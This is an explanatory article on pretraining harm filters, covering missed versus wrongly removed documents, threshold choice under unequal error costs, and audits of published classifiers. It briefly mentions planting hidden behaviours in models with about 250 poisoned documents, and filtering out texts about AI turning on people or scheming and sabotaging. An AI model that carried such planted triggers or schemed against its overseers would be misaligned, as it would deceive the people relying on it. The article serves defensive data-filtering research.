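# Missed and wrongly removed documents in pretraining harm filters: what each error costs and where to set the threshold

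## What does a pretraining harm filter do, and in what two ways can it err?

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model, and it uses most of the text and computing power. The developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, called the corpus, and adjusts the model step by step so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The corpus is divided into documents, such as web pages, research papers, encyclopaedia articles and forum threads.

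Modern corpora are too large for anyone to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained research models on about 500 billion tokens, a modest corpus that still held 409,935,485 documents. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 23.8 trillion training tokens for a large commercial-scale model. The company selected the web portion from the 97 billion pages left after it removed exact duplicates.

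A pretraining harm filter scores the documents meant for pretraining and removes those that score as harmful, so that the model never trains on them. It acts before post-training, where developers do much of their safety work. Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns that model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets for language ability, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant.

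Developers already use such filters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered the pretraining data of these two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused filters it had built for the earlier GPT-4o. Reflection also reports filtering harmful content out of Beam's pretraining data. Developers can also reduce the amount of risky data instead of removing it all. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss to roughly half their size. Developers mostly don't disclose how their filters work or how much they remove. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed frontier developers' public statements in 2025 and found no precise account of either.

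### One document's way through a filter

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, built a filter to remove documents about biology related to biological weapons. It also removed Wikipedia's article on the 2020 Conference USA men's basketball tournament.

The filter first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from virology and related papers. This check comes first because looking up strings takes little compute and needs no specialised hardware. About nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of the terms and stay in the corpus with no further check. The basketball article went on to further checks, presumably because it reports that the organisers called off the tournament after one day over COVID-19.

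The next step is the harm scorer, the classifier, word list or model that scores each document. Here it is a small language model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. It gives each document a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the document belongs to the target. It scores long documents in chunks, and one high-scoring chunk is enough to remove the whole document.

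The team then set the threshold, the score above which they would remove a document, at 0.0105. If the score is read as a probability, this removes any document with more than about a one per cent chance of containing the targeted material. The team said they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The article scored above the threshold, so they removed it.

If the model is to train on the same amount of text, other documents must replace those the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of scientific writing roughly steady. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic instead drew the filtered corpus from a larger initial pool. A wrongly removed document is therefore usually replaced, and the effect on the model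 depends on the replacement as well as on the document lost.

Much of this design comes from the need to limit cost. Chen and colleagues tried scorers that ranged from a list of dangerous names, through a simple word-pair classifier, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harm in its prompt. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus was too expensive, so they used a much smaller model. But a cheap first stage can miss harmful documents, and the classifier cannot catch a document that never reaches it, whatever its setting. A lecture transcript that explained hazardous virology in everyday words, with one listed term or none, would pass into training.

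### The four outcomes

The basketball article and the imagined transcript illustrate the two errors. These errors and the two correct decisions are the only possible outcomes for a document. The counts in the table are invented and assume a corpus of one million documents, 10,000 of them harmful.

| | Document is harmful | Document is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter removes it** | Correct removal: 9,000 | Wrongly removed document (false positive): 49,500 |
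| **Filter keeps it** | Missed document (false negative): 1,000 | Correctly kept: 940,500 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The *base rate* is the share of all documents that are harmful: 10,000 in a million, or 1%.
- *Recall* is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes: 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless documents that the filter removes: 49,500 of 990,000, or 5%.
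- *Precision* is the share of removed documents that are harmful: 9,000 of 58,500, or about 15%.

About 85% of the documents this filter removes are harmless, even though it catches nine in ten harmful documents and removes only one in twenty harmless ones. This is because the base rate of harmful documents is low. Harmless documents outnumber them ninety-nine to one, so one in twenty of the harmless documents is still far more than nine in ten of the harmful ones.

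When the developer raises the threshold, the filter keeps everything it kept before, plus some documents it would have removed. Each added document is a new miss if it is harmful and a wrong removal undone if it is harmless. Raising the threshold can therefore only add misses and only reduce wrong removals, and lowering it does the reverse. If every harmful document scored above every harmless one, some threshold would avoid both errors. With real scorers the two groups overlap, so the developer needs a better scorer to reduce both errors at once.

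The share of documents removed varied widely across the filter settings that O'Brien and colleagues tested. In the final phase of pretraining, which used a smaller and more scientific set of documents, a classifier threshold of 0.0105 removed 4.96% of documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02%. Without the classifier, the filter removed every document with at least two listed terms, which came to 9.36%.

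In the invented corpus, suppose the higher threshold lowers recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 1%. The filter now misses 3,000 harmful documents instead of 1,000, and wrongly removes 9,900 harmless ones instead of 49,500. It therefore keeps 39,600 more harmless documents but misses 2,000 more harmful ones, a ratio of about twenty to one. This trade is worthwhile only if missing one harmful document does less damage than losing twenty harmless ones, which the table doesn't show.

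A threshold can also be interpreted only in relation to the classifier that produces the scores. Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939, but they use a different classifier from the one with the 0.0105 threshold, so the higher number doesn't show that their filter is more lenient. The two thresholds would be comparable only if both teams meant the same thing by "harmful" and both scores were calibrated, so that about 30% of documents with a score of 0.3 really were harmful, and likewise at every other score.

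### Harmful in what sense?

Papers on pretraining harm filters often mean different things by "harmful". O'Brien's and Chen's filters both target hazardous knowledge, meaning facts or skills that would help someone cause serious harm. A typical target is a research paper on the mutations that let a bird-flu virus spread through the air between mammals. The paper is sober in tone and may be valuable to vaccine researchers. The only worry is that a model trained on it could help a malicious user. Chen and colleagues cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

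Toxic or abusive text is an older target. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, sorts web pages into five categories, including hate and violence, sexual content, and self-inflicted harm. One of its examples is the pro-anorexia community, whose pages encourage readers to starve themselves. Developers fear that a model trained on such pages will produce similar text.

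Some filters now also target text that depicts AI systems behaving badly, such as a plot summary in which the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew. A model that later acts as an AI assistant may draw on the text about AI in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this idea by removing such text with word lists, which flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

Filters for hazardous knowledge aim to limit what a model can do. Filters for toxic text and for stories of misaligned AI aim mainly to change how it tends to act, including whether it deceives, abuses or goes along with harmful requests. A filter can also aim at both. Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how an AI could scheme or sabotage, in the hope of making a model both less able and less inclined to do so. The distinction still matters for judging how much harm an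 error does, because a few stray documents may not affect a model's knowledge and its tendencies in the same way.

What counts as an error also depends on the filter's target. Suppose a filter removes a public-health page on botulinum toxin that explains how home-canned food becomes dangerous, what the symptoms are and when to call a doctor. The removal is plainly wrong if the filter targets abusive text or stories about misaligned AI. If it targets hazardous knowledge, whether the removal is an error depends on how that target is defined. If the definition covers only instructions for making a weapon, the page is harmless. But if it covers any text that adds to a model's knowledge of dangerous toxins, a careful person could label the page harmful and call its removal correct.

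O'Brien and colleagues print examples of documents their filter removed, and these show both situations. One is a programmers' discussion of how to disguise compiled code, which no definition of biological danger covers. Another is a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease. Whether removing it was a mistake depends on how much ordinary medical microbiology one is willing to lose to keep a model ignorant of dangerous microbiology. Tice and colleagues' work raises the same difficulty. They wanted to know how depictions of misaligned AI affect a model, but one of their word lists covered general discussion of AI, so their filter would probably also remove a neutral news report about an AI company. That removal would be an error if the target is misaligned AI, but not if it is any discussion of AI.

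Mendu and colleagues try to deal with this by adding a category. They call a page toxic if it promotes harm and topical if it discusses the harm neutrally, as a news report or a suicide-prevention article does. They argue that filters with only "safe" and "toxic" categories tend to remove the prevention article because it contains words like "self-harm". In the web corpora they examined, toxic pages made up 2.1–4.1% and topical pages 3.4–10.6%, so the decision about topical pages can change the number of wrong removals more than any tuning of the scorer. The extra category helps, but the boundary is still unclear. Two specialists, each with more than five years' experience of judging such content, labelled 491 pages, and their agreement was 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Most of the team's classifier's false positives were pages that report someone's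 hateful statement without endorsing it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this dependence on context among the obstacles to filtering, along with the many languages of internet text and cultural bias in judgements of what is offensive. A filter's measured error rate therefore depends on whose labels it is compared with, so two teams can run the same filter on the same corpus and correctly report different numbers of wrong removals.

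### Why the two errors may differ in cost

Even with the definition fixed, the two errors have different effects. A miss lets the model train on something the developer did not want it to learn, while a wrong removal deprives it of something it could have learned. One error may be more serious than the other, and the seriousness of each may vary by document. Missing a paper matters more if it is the only source of a crucial step than if a hundred other missed papers contain the same material. Similarly, wrongly removing a page matters more if it is the only good explanation of its subject than if it has near-copies throughout the corpus.

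Wrong removals are also easier to overlook. A harmful answer attracts attention, whereas a slightly worse answer about food safety looks like an ordinary weakness of the model. Reflection found a related problem in quality filters, the rules developers use to discard spam and badly formed pages. The company ran the standard rules on mathematics, code and science pages it had selected by other means, and the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each field.

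Researchers who have run these experiments worry about different errors. In a blog post on EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* study, the researchers write that removing nearly a tenth of the training data did little harm on most benchmarks, which moved them towards seeing underfiltering as the more common problem. Their evidence comes from filtering for one target, biology, and from tests that mostly measure general knowledge. For toxic text, Mendu and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that overly aggressive filtering may make a model's output more toxic.

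## Which threshold follows when the two errors cost different amounts?

The choice between the higher and lower threshold for the invented corpus depends on what each error costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard rule for classifiers whose errors have unequal costs, such as a bank's fraud detector. The rule needs a calibrated score and a fixed cost for each error. Pretraining filters usually have neither, but the rule is still worth deriving because it shows the assumptions behind a choice of threshold.

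### The rule for fixed costs

Let *p* be the probability that a document is harmful, *M* the cost of missing a harmful document, and *W* the cost of wrongly removing a harmless one. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

If the developer keeps the document, the expected cost is *p* × *M*, because the decision is a mistake only if the document is harmful. If the developer removes it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Removal is therefore cheaper when

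*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Adding *p* × *W* to both sides gives *p* × (*M* + *W*) > *W*, so the developer should remove the document when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is a 0.5 probability of harm. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a wrong removal, the threshold is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the developer should remove even documents that are 98% likely to be harmless. Among 101 documents exactly at this threshold, on average one is harmful and 100 are harmless. Keeping them all costs one miss, which equals the cost of the 100 wrong removals from removing them all. Elkan similarly argues that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate.

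The base rate doesn't appear in the formula because *p* already includes it. If harmful documents become rarer, the calibrated scores fall and the threshold stays the same.

Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different starting points. In his example, a loan dataset assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. For a filter, the natural starting point is removal, after which the model trains on a replacement document. *W* is then how much more useful a harmless document is than its replacement. *M* is the damage a harmful document does, minus anything useful the model learns from it but wouldn't learn from the replacement. A dangerous virology paper that also helps vaccine researchers therefore has an *M* smaller than the damage it does. If the replacements are as good as the harmless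 documents they displace, *W* is zero, the threshold is zero, and the developer should remove any document that has any chance of being harmful.

### Reading two published thresholds backwards

The formula can also be solved for the cost ratio. A threshold *t* implies that a miss costs (1 − *t*)/*t* times as much as a wrong removal. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, which implies that a miss costs about 94 times as much as a wrong removal. Chen and colleagues used 0.939, which implies that a wrong removal costs about 15 times as much as a miss. Read literally, the two teams disagree about the relative cost of the errors by a factor of about 1,450, although both were trying to keep weapons-related knowledge out of a model.

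This reading is wrong, mainly because neither score is a calibrated probability for the documents it was applied to. About a third of the examples that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier belonged to the target. A classifier trained on that mixture tends to give scores that would be calibrated if a third of documents were harmful. The documents it went on to judge had a different mix. When the team had a larger language model label about 75,000 web pages that the word list had flagged, that model put only 11% of them in the target.

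Elkan's formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes amounts to multiplying the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. A score of 0.0105 means odds of 1 to 94. The odds of harm were about 1 to 1.9 in the training examples and 1 to 7.8 in the flagged web pages, so the corrected odds are about 1 to 380. With this correction, setting the threshold at that score implies that one miss is as bad as about 380 wrong removals, instead of 94.

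The corrected number is little more reliable than the first. Elkan's correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, and that harmful documents in the corpus otherwise resemble those in the training examples. But most of the team's harmful examples were research papers or a model's rewrites of them, and a web corpus contains many other kinds of documents. Also, one high-scoring chunk is enough to remove a document, so a long harmless document is more likely to be wrongly removed than a short one.

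A score can be badly calibrated and still rank documents well. Elkan describes how naive Bayes, a simple classifier, usually gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1 but tends to rank them correctly. A developer with such a score can build any filter that a calibrated version would allow by setting the threshold at a different value. Elkan advises finding that threshold by experiment.

Neither team derived its threshold from the costs of the two errors. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did little tuning, for fear of overfitting. They also trained a model with the threshold at 0.5, which would imply that the two errors cost the same, but presumably they hadn't changed their view of those costs between the two runs. Chen and colleagues compared the effects of a range of thresholds and picked one that reduced harmful knowledge without significantly reducing harmless knowledge.

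Choosing a threshold by its effects comes closer to judging the real costs of errors than choosing it from the scores alone. Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, analysed the general procedure of training the scorer in the ordinary way, then tuning the threshold on separate data for whatever measure the user cares about. For a broad family of measures, they proved an upper bound on how far the result can fall short of the best possible, and this bound shrinks as the scorer's probability estimates improve. The costs needn't be known during training because they affect only the threshold.

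### When one more miss doesn't add a fixed amount of harm

Better calibration would not fix the rule, because it also assumes that every miss adds the same harm however many others get through. Elkan allows costs to differ between cases. A missed fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, and a filter could likewise treat a missed laboratory protocol as more harmful than a missed news report. But the rule can't account for documents whose effects depend on one another. The hundredth copy of a protocol may teach a model almost nothing, while a behaviour may appear only after the model has seen a certain number of examples.

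Three simple curves cover the main possibilities. Each gives the total harm *H* when the filter misses *n* documents.

- Proportional: *H* = *a* × *n*. Every miss adds the same harm, *a*, as Elkan's rule assumes.
- Saturating: *H* = *a* × ln(1 + *n*/*k*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The first few misses do most of the damage and later ones mostly repeat them. The constant *k* sets how soon the repetition begins.
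- Step-shaped: *H* = 0 while *n* is below some count *s*, and a fixed amount from *s* upwards.

The table applies these curves to the invented corpus and adds a fourth option that catches 98% of harmful documents but removes 30% of harmless ones. Wrongly removing one harmless document costs one unit. Missing all 10,000 harmful documents costs a million units on every curve, an average of 100 per document. The saturating curve has *k* = 100, and the step curve jumps at 250 misses.

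| | No filter | Higher threshold | Lower threshold | Very low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong removals | 0 | 9,900 | 49,500 | 297,000 |
| Total cost, proportional | 1,000,000 | 309,900 | **149,500** | 317,000 |
| Total cost, saturating | 1,000,000 | 754,000 | 569,000 | **535,000** |
| Total cost, step-shaped | 1,000,000 | 1,009,900 | 1,049,500 | **297,000** |

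A developer who used the average cost of 100 per miss would choose the same threshold in all three cases, but that threshold would be correct only in the proportional case.

The repair is to use the cost of the next error instead of the average error. Suppose the developer raises the threshold slightly and the filter now keeps 1,000 documents that it used to remove, all with a calibrated probability close to *t*. About 1,000 × *t* of them are harmful and the rest are harmless. Let *h* be the harm that one more miss adds at the current number of misses, and *w* the loss from one more wrong removal at the current number of those. The change adds 1,000 × *t* × *h* in harm and saves 1,000 × (1 − *t*) × *w*. At the best threshold a small move in either direction gains nothing, so the two amounts are equal and

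*t* = *w* / (*w* + *h*).

This is Elkan's formula with marginal costs in place of fixed ones. The loss *w* can also vary, because removing a page loses little when the corpus contains near-copies of it.

The marginal rule is hard to use because *h* depends on the number of misses, which depends on the threshold. On the saturating curve, *h* is *a*/(*k* + *n*). In the example, *h* is about 70 units at 3,000 misses and 197 at 1,000, which gives thresholds of 0.014 and 0.005. A filter that misses more documents therefore seems to justify a more lenient threshold. The rule's condition can hold at several thresholds, and one of them may be worse than any other threshold near it.

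Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, prove a general version, in which the best threshold is a ratio of marginal values. They stress that this condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee that a best threshold exists. *Consistent Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022) turns the idea into an iterative procedure. Each round computes the marginal costs at the current error rates, finds the best classifier as if those costs were fixed, and averages it with the earlier ones. The convergence proof covers smooth, convex costs, but a saturating curve isn't convex and a step isn't smooth. For a filter, it is therefore safer to compare total costs over the whole range of thresholds, as the table does.

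With the step-shaped curve, one more miss adds no harm between 250 and 10,000 misses, so *h* is zero and the marginal rule gives a threshold of 1, which removes nothing. A filter that cannot get below 250 misses is worse than no filter, since it removes harmless documents and prevents none of the harm. Raising its recall from 70% to 90% still prevents no harm and removes another 39,600 harmless documents. But if the filter can get below 250 misses, the very low threshold prevents harm that outweighs the loss of harmless documents by more than two to one.

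Keeping the number of missed harmful documents small is hard in a real corpus. If 1% of 410 million documents were harmful, a filter would need a recall of about 99.994% to miss fewer than 250. If a first-stage word list missed a few hundred harmful documents, the filter could not reach that recall.

This argument holds only if the developer knows where the step is. Suppose instead that it could lie anywhere from 10 to 100,000 misses, with each factor of ten equally likely. Cutting misses from 3,000 to 1,000 then lowers the chance of having crossed the step by about 12 percentage points. If crossing it causes a loss of a million units, the reduction is worth about 119,000 units, three times the loss from the extra wrong removals. Expected harm now grows with the logarithm of the number of misses, and higher recall is again worth the extra wrong removals.

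### Capping one error when nobody can price it

Often nobody can put a number on *M*, because that would mean deciding how many lost pages of microbiology equal one more person who can grow a dangerous pathogen. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in disease screening, where the harms of an error include anxiety and pain. Clinicians fix the share of sick patients that a test must catch, then look for the test that does so with the fewest false alarms. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, after the same approach in hypothesis testing.

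A filter's developer could decide to miss at most 5% of harmful documents and, within that limit, remove as few harmless ones as possible. This requires a score that ranks documents well, but the score needn't be calibrated and the developer needn't estimate what each error costs. The developer collects labelled harmful documents that the scorer wasn't trained on, scores them, and sets the threshold so that at least 95% of them fall above it.

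Setting the threshold so that exactly 5% of the sample falls below it often fails to keep the error rate within 5% on the full population. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried the equivalent on 1,000 simulated data sets, and about half of the resulting classifiers exceeded the cap, because a random sample is about as likely to understate a classifier's error rate as to overstate it. Using the same data to train a classifier and set its threshold causes a further shortfall. Huang found that classifiers tuned this way to catch 95% of cases caught fewer than 95% of new cases on average.

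Tong and colleagues correct for chance by choosing a stricter threshold, so that the probability of breaking the cap stays below a tolerance such as 5%. The method needs a minimum amount of labelled data because its strictest possible threshold is just below the lowest score of any harmful document in the sample. If the filter really missed 5% of harmful documents, it would catch all of a sample of *N* with probability 0.95 to the power *N*, which first drops below 5% at *N* = 59. By the same calculation, a 1% cap needs 299 documents, and guaranteeing fewer than 250 misses among 4.1 million harmful documents needs about 49,000, all of which the filter would have to catch. A better scorer doesn't lower these minimums. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026), which aims to control both errors by leaving some cases undecided, likewise finds that even a score that separates the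 classes needs enough labelled examples to pass the method's checks.

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled documents are independent draws from the same population as the harmful documents in the corpus. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is probably the weakest point for a pretraining filter, because developers label the harmful documents they know how to find. If the sample is mostly research papers, the cap does not cover a forum thread that explains the same method in slang.

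A cap on the miss rate also lets the number of misses grow with the corpus. A developer who keeps the 5% limit while training on ten times as much of the same kind of text lets through ten times as many harmful documents. If harm depends on the count, the permitted rate has to fall as the corpus grows. The method suits a step-shaped harm curve when the step is known and the filter can keep misses below it. The right policy is then to cap misses just below the step and save as many harmless documents as possible.

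Setting a cap on the miss rate still requires a judgement about how bad each error is. In the invented corpus, tightening the cap from 10% to 2% catches 800 more harmful documents and removes 247,500 more harmless ones. A developer who chooses 2% is acting as if missing one harmful document were at least as bad as removing about 309 harmless ones. Tong and colleagues propose plotting the other error against every possible cap, with margins for sampling error, so that developers can see this trade-off before they choose.

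### The cost judgement inside F1

Many developers compare classifiers by their F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2*C* / (2*C* + *W* + *M*), where *C* is now the number of correct removals, *W* the number of wrong removals and *M* the number of misses. F1 can look neutral between the two errors because the formula gives them equal weight.

In the invented corpus, F1 is 0.52 at the higher threshold and 0.26 at the lower one, so a developer who maximised F1 would choose the higher threshold. But if one miss is as bad as 100 wrong removals, the errors at the higher threshold are, in total, more than twice as bad as those at the lower one.

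Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) show in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, with calibrated scores, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.96 therefore gets a threshold of 0.48, which by Elkan's rule treats a miss as 1.08 times as bad as a wrong removal. If the best F1 is 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 and a miss is treated as three times as bad. A ratio of 100 would require a nearly useless classifier, with a best F1 of about 0.02. The implied weight of a miss thus depends on how good the classifier is, although the damage a missed document does to the model does not. Lipton and colleagues also prove that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by flagging everything, so a filter tuned that way would delete the whole corpus.

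When the scorer does better than chance, rarer positives instead raise the threshold that maximises F1, so the filter catches a smaller share of them. Holzmann and Klar calculated this threshold for positive and negative scores that follow two bell curves with centres one standard deviation apart. It catches 45% of the positives when one case in ten is positive, 14% at one in a hundred, and 3% at one in a thousand. Harmful documents are rare in most corpora, so a developer who maximises F1 may get a filter that misses most of them.

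A high F1 on test documents doesn't guarantee a good filter either. Chen and colleagues' best classifier by F1 scored 0.96 and the runner-up 0.94. When they added the better one as a second step after the runner-up, the trained model's score on hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect the problem is the test documents, which a language model wrote and which may not resemble real pretraining text. A mismatch would make any measure computed on them unreliable, not only F1.

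*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) compares several ways to choose a threshold and argues that the choice of method depends on what the developer knows about how bad each error is and on whether the scores are calibrated. A developer who hasn't yet decided how bad each error is can still compare scorers. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) recommend judging probability forecasts over a range of thresholds and base rates. They provide a version of the Brier score, a standard accuracy measure, that covers only a chosen range. Someone who thinks a miss is 10 to 1,000 times as bad as a wrong removal would compare scorers on calibrated thresholds from about 0.001 to 0.09, and could ignore their performance near 0.5.

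## How many harmful documents does a filter miss, and how many harmless ones does it remove?

Suppose a corpus has about 410 million documents and 500 billion tokens, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used. Suppose also that one document in a thousand is harmful (a base rate of 0.1%), and that the filter has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

The corpus then holds 410,000 harmful documents, and the filter misses 2% of them, or 8,200. It also removes 1% of the 409.6 million harmless documents, or about 4.1 million. The average document has about 1,220 tokens, so the filter wrongly removes about 5 billion tokens and misses about 10 million harmful ones. About 402,000 of the 4.5 million removed documents are harmful, a precision of about 9%.

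Calculating with odds gives the same precision. The filter is 98 times as likely to remove a given harmful document as a given harmless one, so the odds that a document is harmful rise 98-fold, from 1:999 in the corpus to about 1:10 among removed documents. For half of the removed documents to be harmful at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, the same as the base rate.

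Researchers have used about 250 documents to plant hidden behaviours in models. A filter would need a recall of about 99.94% to miss fewer than 250 harmful documents in this corpus. The table repeats the calculation for a base rate ten times lower and for a corpus forty times larger. The larger corpus has 20 trillion tokens, slightly fewer than Reflection lists for Beam.

| | 500 billion tokens, base rate 0.1% | 500 billion tokens, base rate 0.01% | 20 trillion tokens, base rate 0.1% | 20 trillion tokens, base rate 0.01% |
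|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 410,000 | 41,000 | 16.4 million | 1.64 million |
| Missed | 8,200 | 820 | 328,000 | 32,800 |
| Wrongly removed | 4.1 million | 4.1 million | 164 million | 164 million |
| Precision | 9% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Recall needed for fewer than 250 misses | 99.94% | 99.39% | 99.9985% | 99.985% |

When harmful documents make up a smaller share of the corpus, a filter misses fewer of them but wrongly removes about the same number of harmless ones, so its precision falls sharply. A larger corpus increases both errors proportionally and doesn't change precision.

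Conversely, a filter can look precise because its target is common. *DETER* (2026), which uses medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, describes a filter that removes a fifth of all tokens to catch 99% of medical documents, at a precision of 0.45. If the test documents resemble the corpus and medical documents are of ordinary length, about 9% of the corpus is medical and the filter removes about 12% of everything else. If the target made up only 0.1% of the corpus, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision under 1%. The threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus.

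When harmful documents are rare, a filter can miss most of them and still have high accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a keyword filter for 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter caught only a third of the toxic comments, yet its accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with about 94% for a filter that removed nothing.

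### Why error rates on a test set don't carry over

The calculations above need a recall and a false-positive rate for the real corpus, but developers usually have these rates only for a test set. O'Brien and colleagues tested their word list on 30,330 labelled documents, 36% of which were in the target category. The list had 98.2% recall and 44% precision, which implies that it flagged about 13,500 of the 19,521 harmless documents, a false-positive rate of 69%. But on the real pretraining corpus it flagged only 8.42% of all documents, so its false-positive rate there cannot be much above 8%.

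The difference comes from the kind of harmless documents in the test. About a third were web pages the team had collected from those the list had already flagged, so the list was certain to flag them all again. The rest were mostly general biology papers and rewrites of them, and the list flagged about 53% of these. The test therefore shows how well the list separates dangerous biology from ordinary biology. Most harmless web pages aren't about biology, and few contain two terms like "phlebovirus" and "paratope".

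The recall figure has a similar problem, so it is probably too high. Nearly a tenth of the harmful test documents were also web pages that the list had already flagged, so its recall on them was 100% by construction. The rest were papers, or rewrites of papers, from the collection the team had used to build the list. The test therefore couldn't include any harmful web page with fewer than two listed terms.

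The list flagged about 34.5 million documents in the real corpus, which allows a rough estimate of its errors. In a sample of flagged web pages labelled by a language model, 11% belonged to the target. If the same share applies to the whole corpus, the list removed about 3.9 million targeted documents and 30.6 million others, a false-positive rate of 7.5%. The number of misses depends on the list's recall on web text, which nobody has measured. If recall is 98.2%, as on the test set, the list missed about 72,000 targeted documents, and if it is 90%, about 440,000.

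O'Brien and colleagues say they didn't measure their filters' errors on the real data because labelling enough of it would be very hard. They infer that recall was high enough because the trained models knew little about the target topic. This is evidence about the effect of the missed documents, but it doesn't show how many the filters missed.

Two classifiers with similar test results can also make different errors on a corpus. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large language model, describes two classifiers that its developers trained to find useful factual documents, one with 0.5 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion. They did about equally well on the test but ranked corpus documents very differently, especially those that the larger one scored above 0.8. Adding these documents to the training data gave the most consistent gains on benchmarks, so the smaller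 classifier had been rejecting valuable text. Running the larger one on the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so the developers first narrowed the corpus with filters that needed less compute and kept about 95% of the relevant documents.

### An audit of one widely available classifier

The most informative check on real pretraining data is in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), from the SafeLM project. Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to score documents for toxic and otherwise unsafe text from 0 (safe) to 5 (severely harmful), and weighted the training to favour recall. They compared its scores with GPT-4o-mini's on 3,001 held-out documents. If scores of 3 or more are treated as harmful, the published counts give a recall of 56%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a precision of 75%. Of the 38 documents that GPT-4o-mini rated 5, the classifier gave 9 a score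 of 0.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) ran the classifier on a pool of more than a trillion tokens, and it scored 4.7% of the distinct documents at 3 or above. Claude Opus 4.6 then rescored samples of these documents. Of 975 documents that the classifier had scored 5, Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain ownership records, lists of piracy keywords, search-engine spam, chemical safety data sheets, and source code. Claude also gave lower scores to 85% of the documents the classifier had scored 3 and 98% of those it had scored 4.

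These results give only a range for precision at a threshold of 3, because a document whose score falls from 5 to 4 still counts as harmful. Combining the three groups in proportion to their size gives a precision between 10% and 40%, compared with 75% on the original test.

The contrast is sharper for the top score: GPT-4o-mini agreed with 19 of the classifier's 28 scores of 5 (68%) in the original test, while Claude agreed with 2.7% of the 5s in its check. Both the documents and the judge differed between the two checks, so the drop could reflect unfamiliar kinds of text, a stricter judge, or both. Having both models score the same sample would separate the two causes.

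The audit covered only documents that scored 3 or more, so, as Minder and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure how many harmful documents scored lower. In the original test, 2.3% of the documents below the threshold were harmful by GPT-4o-mini's labels. At that rate, a corpus of 500 million documents would contain about 11 million harmful documents that the filter missed, though Claude would presumably label fewer of them harmful. Minder and colleagues used the scores mainly to choose where to insert moral commentary, so false alarms did little damage. A developer who deleted the same documents would lose a great deal of harmless text and still wouldn't know how much harmful text remained.

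### Why misses are so much harder to count

To estimate precision, a developer labels a random sample of the removed documents. Misses are harder to count because they are among the documents the filter kept, which are far more numerous and almost all harmless. For example, the first filter in *DEMUN* (2026), a project that searches library scans for music notation, processed about 4 million pages and flagged about 100,000, of which about 1,500 had music on them. Checking the flagged pages was enough to calculate a false-positive rate of about 2.5%, but finding every missed page would require checking the other 3.9 million or so.

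A random sample of the kept documents can replace a full search of them. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the usual method in document retrieval: sample both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents, estimate how many relevant documents each group contains, and calculate recall from the two estimates. For a filter, the difficulty is that the sample of kept documents has to be large.

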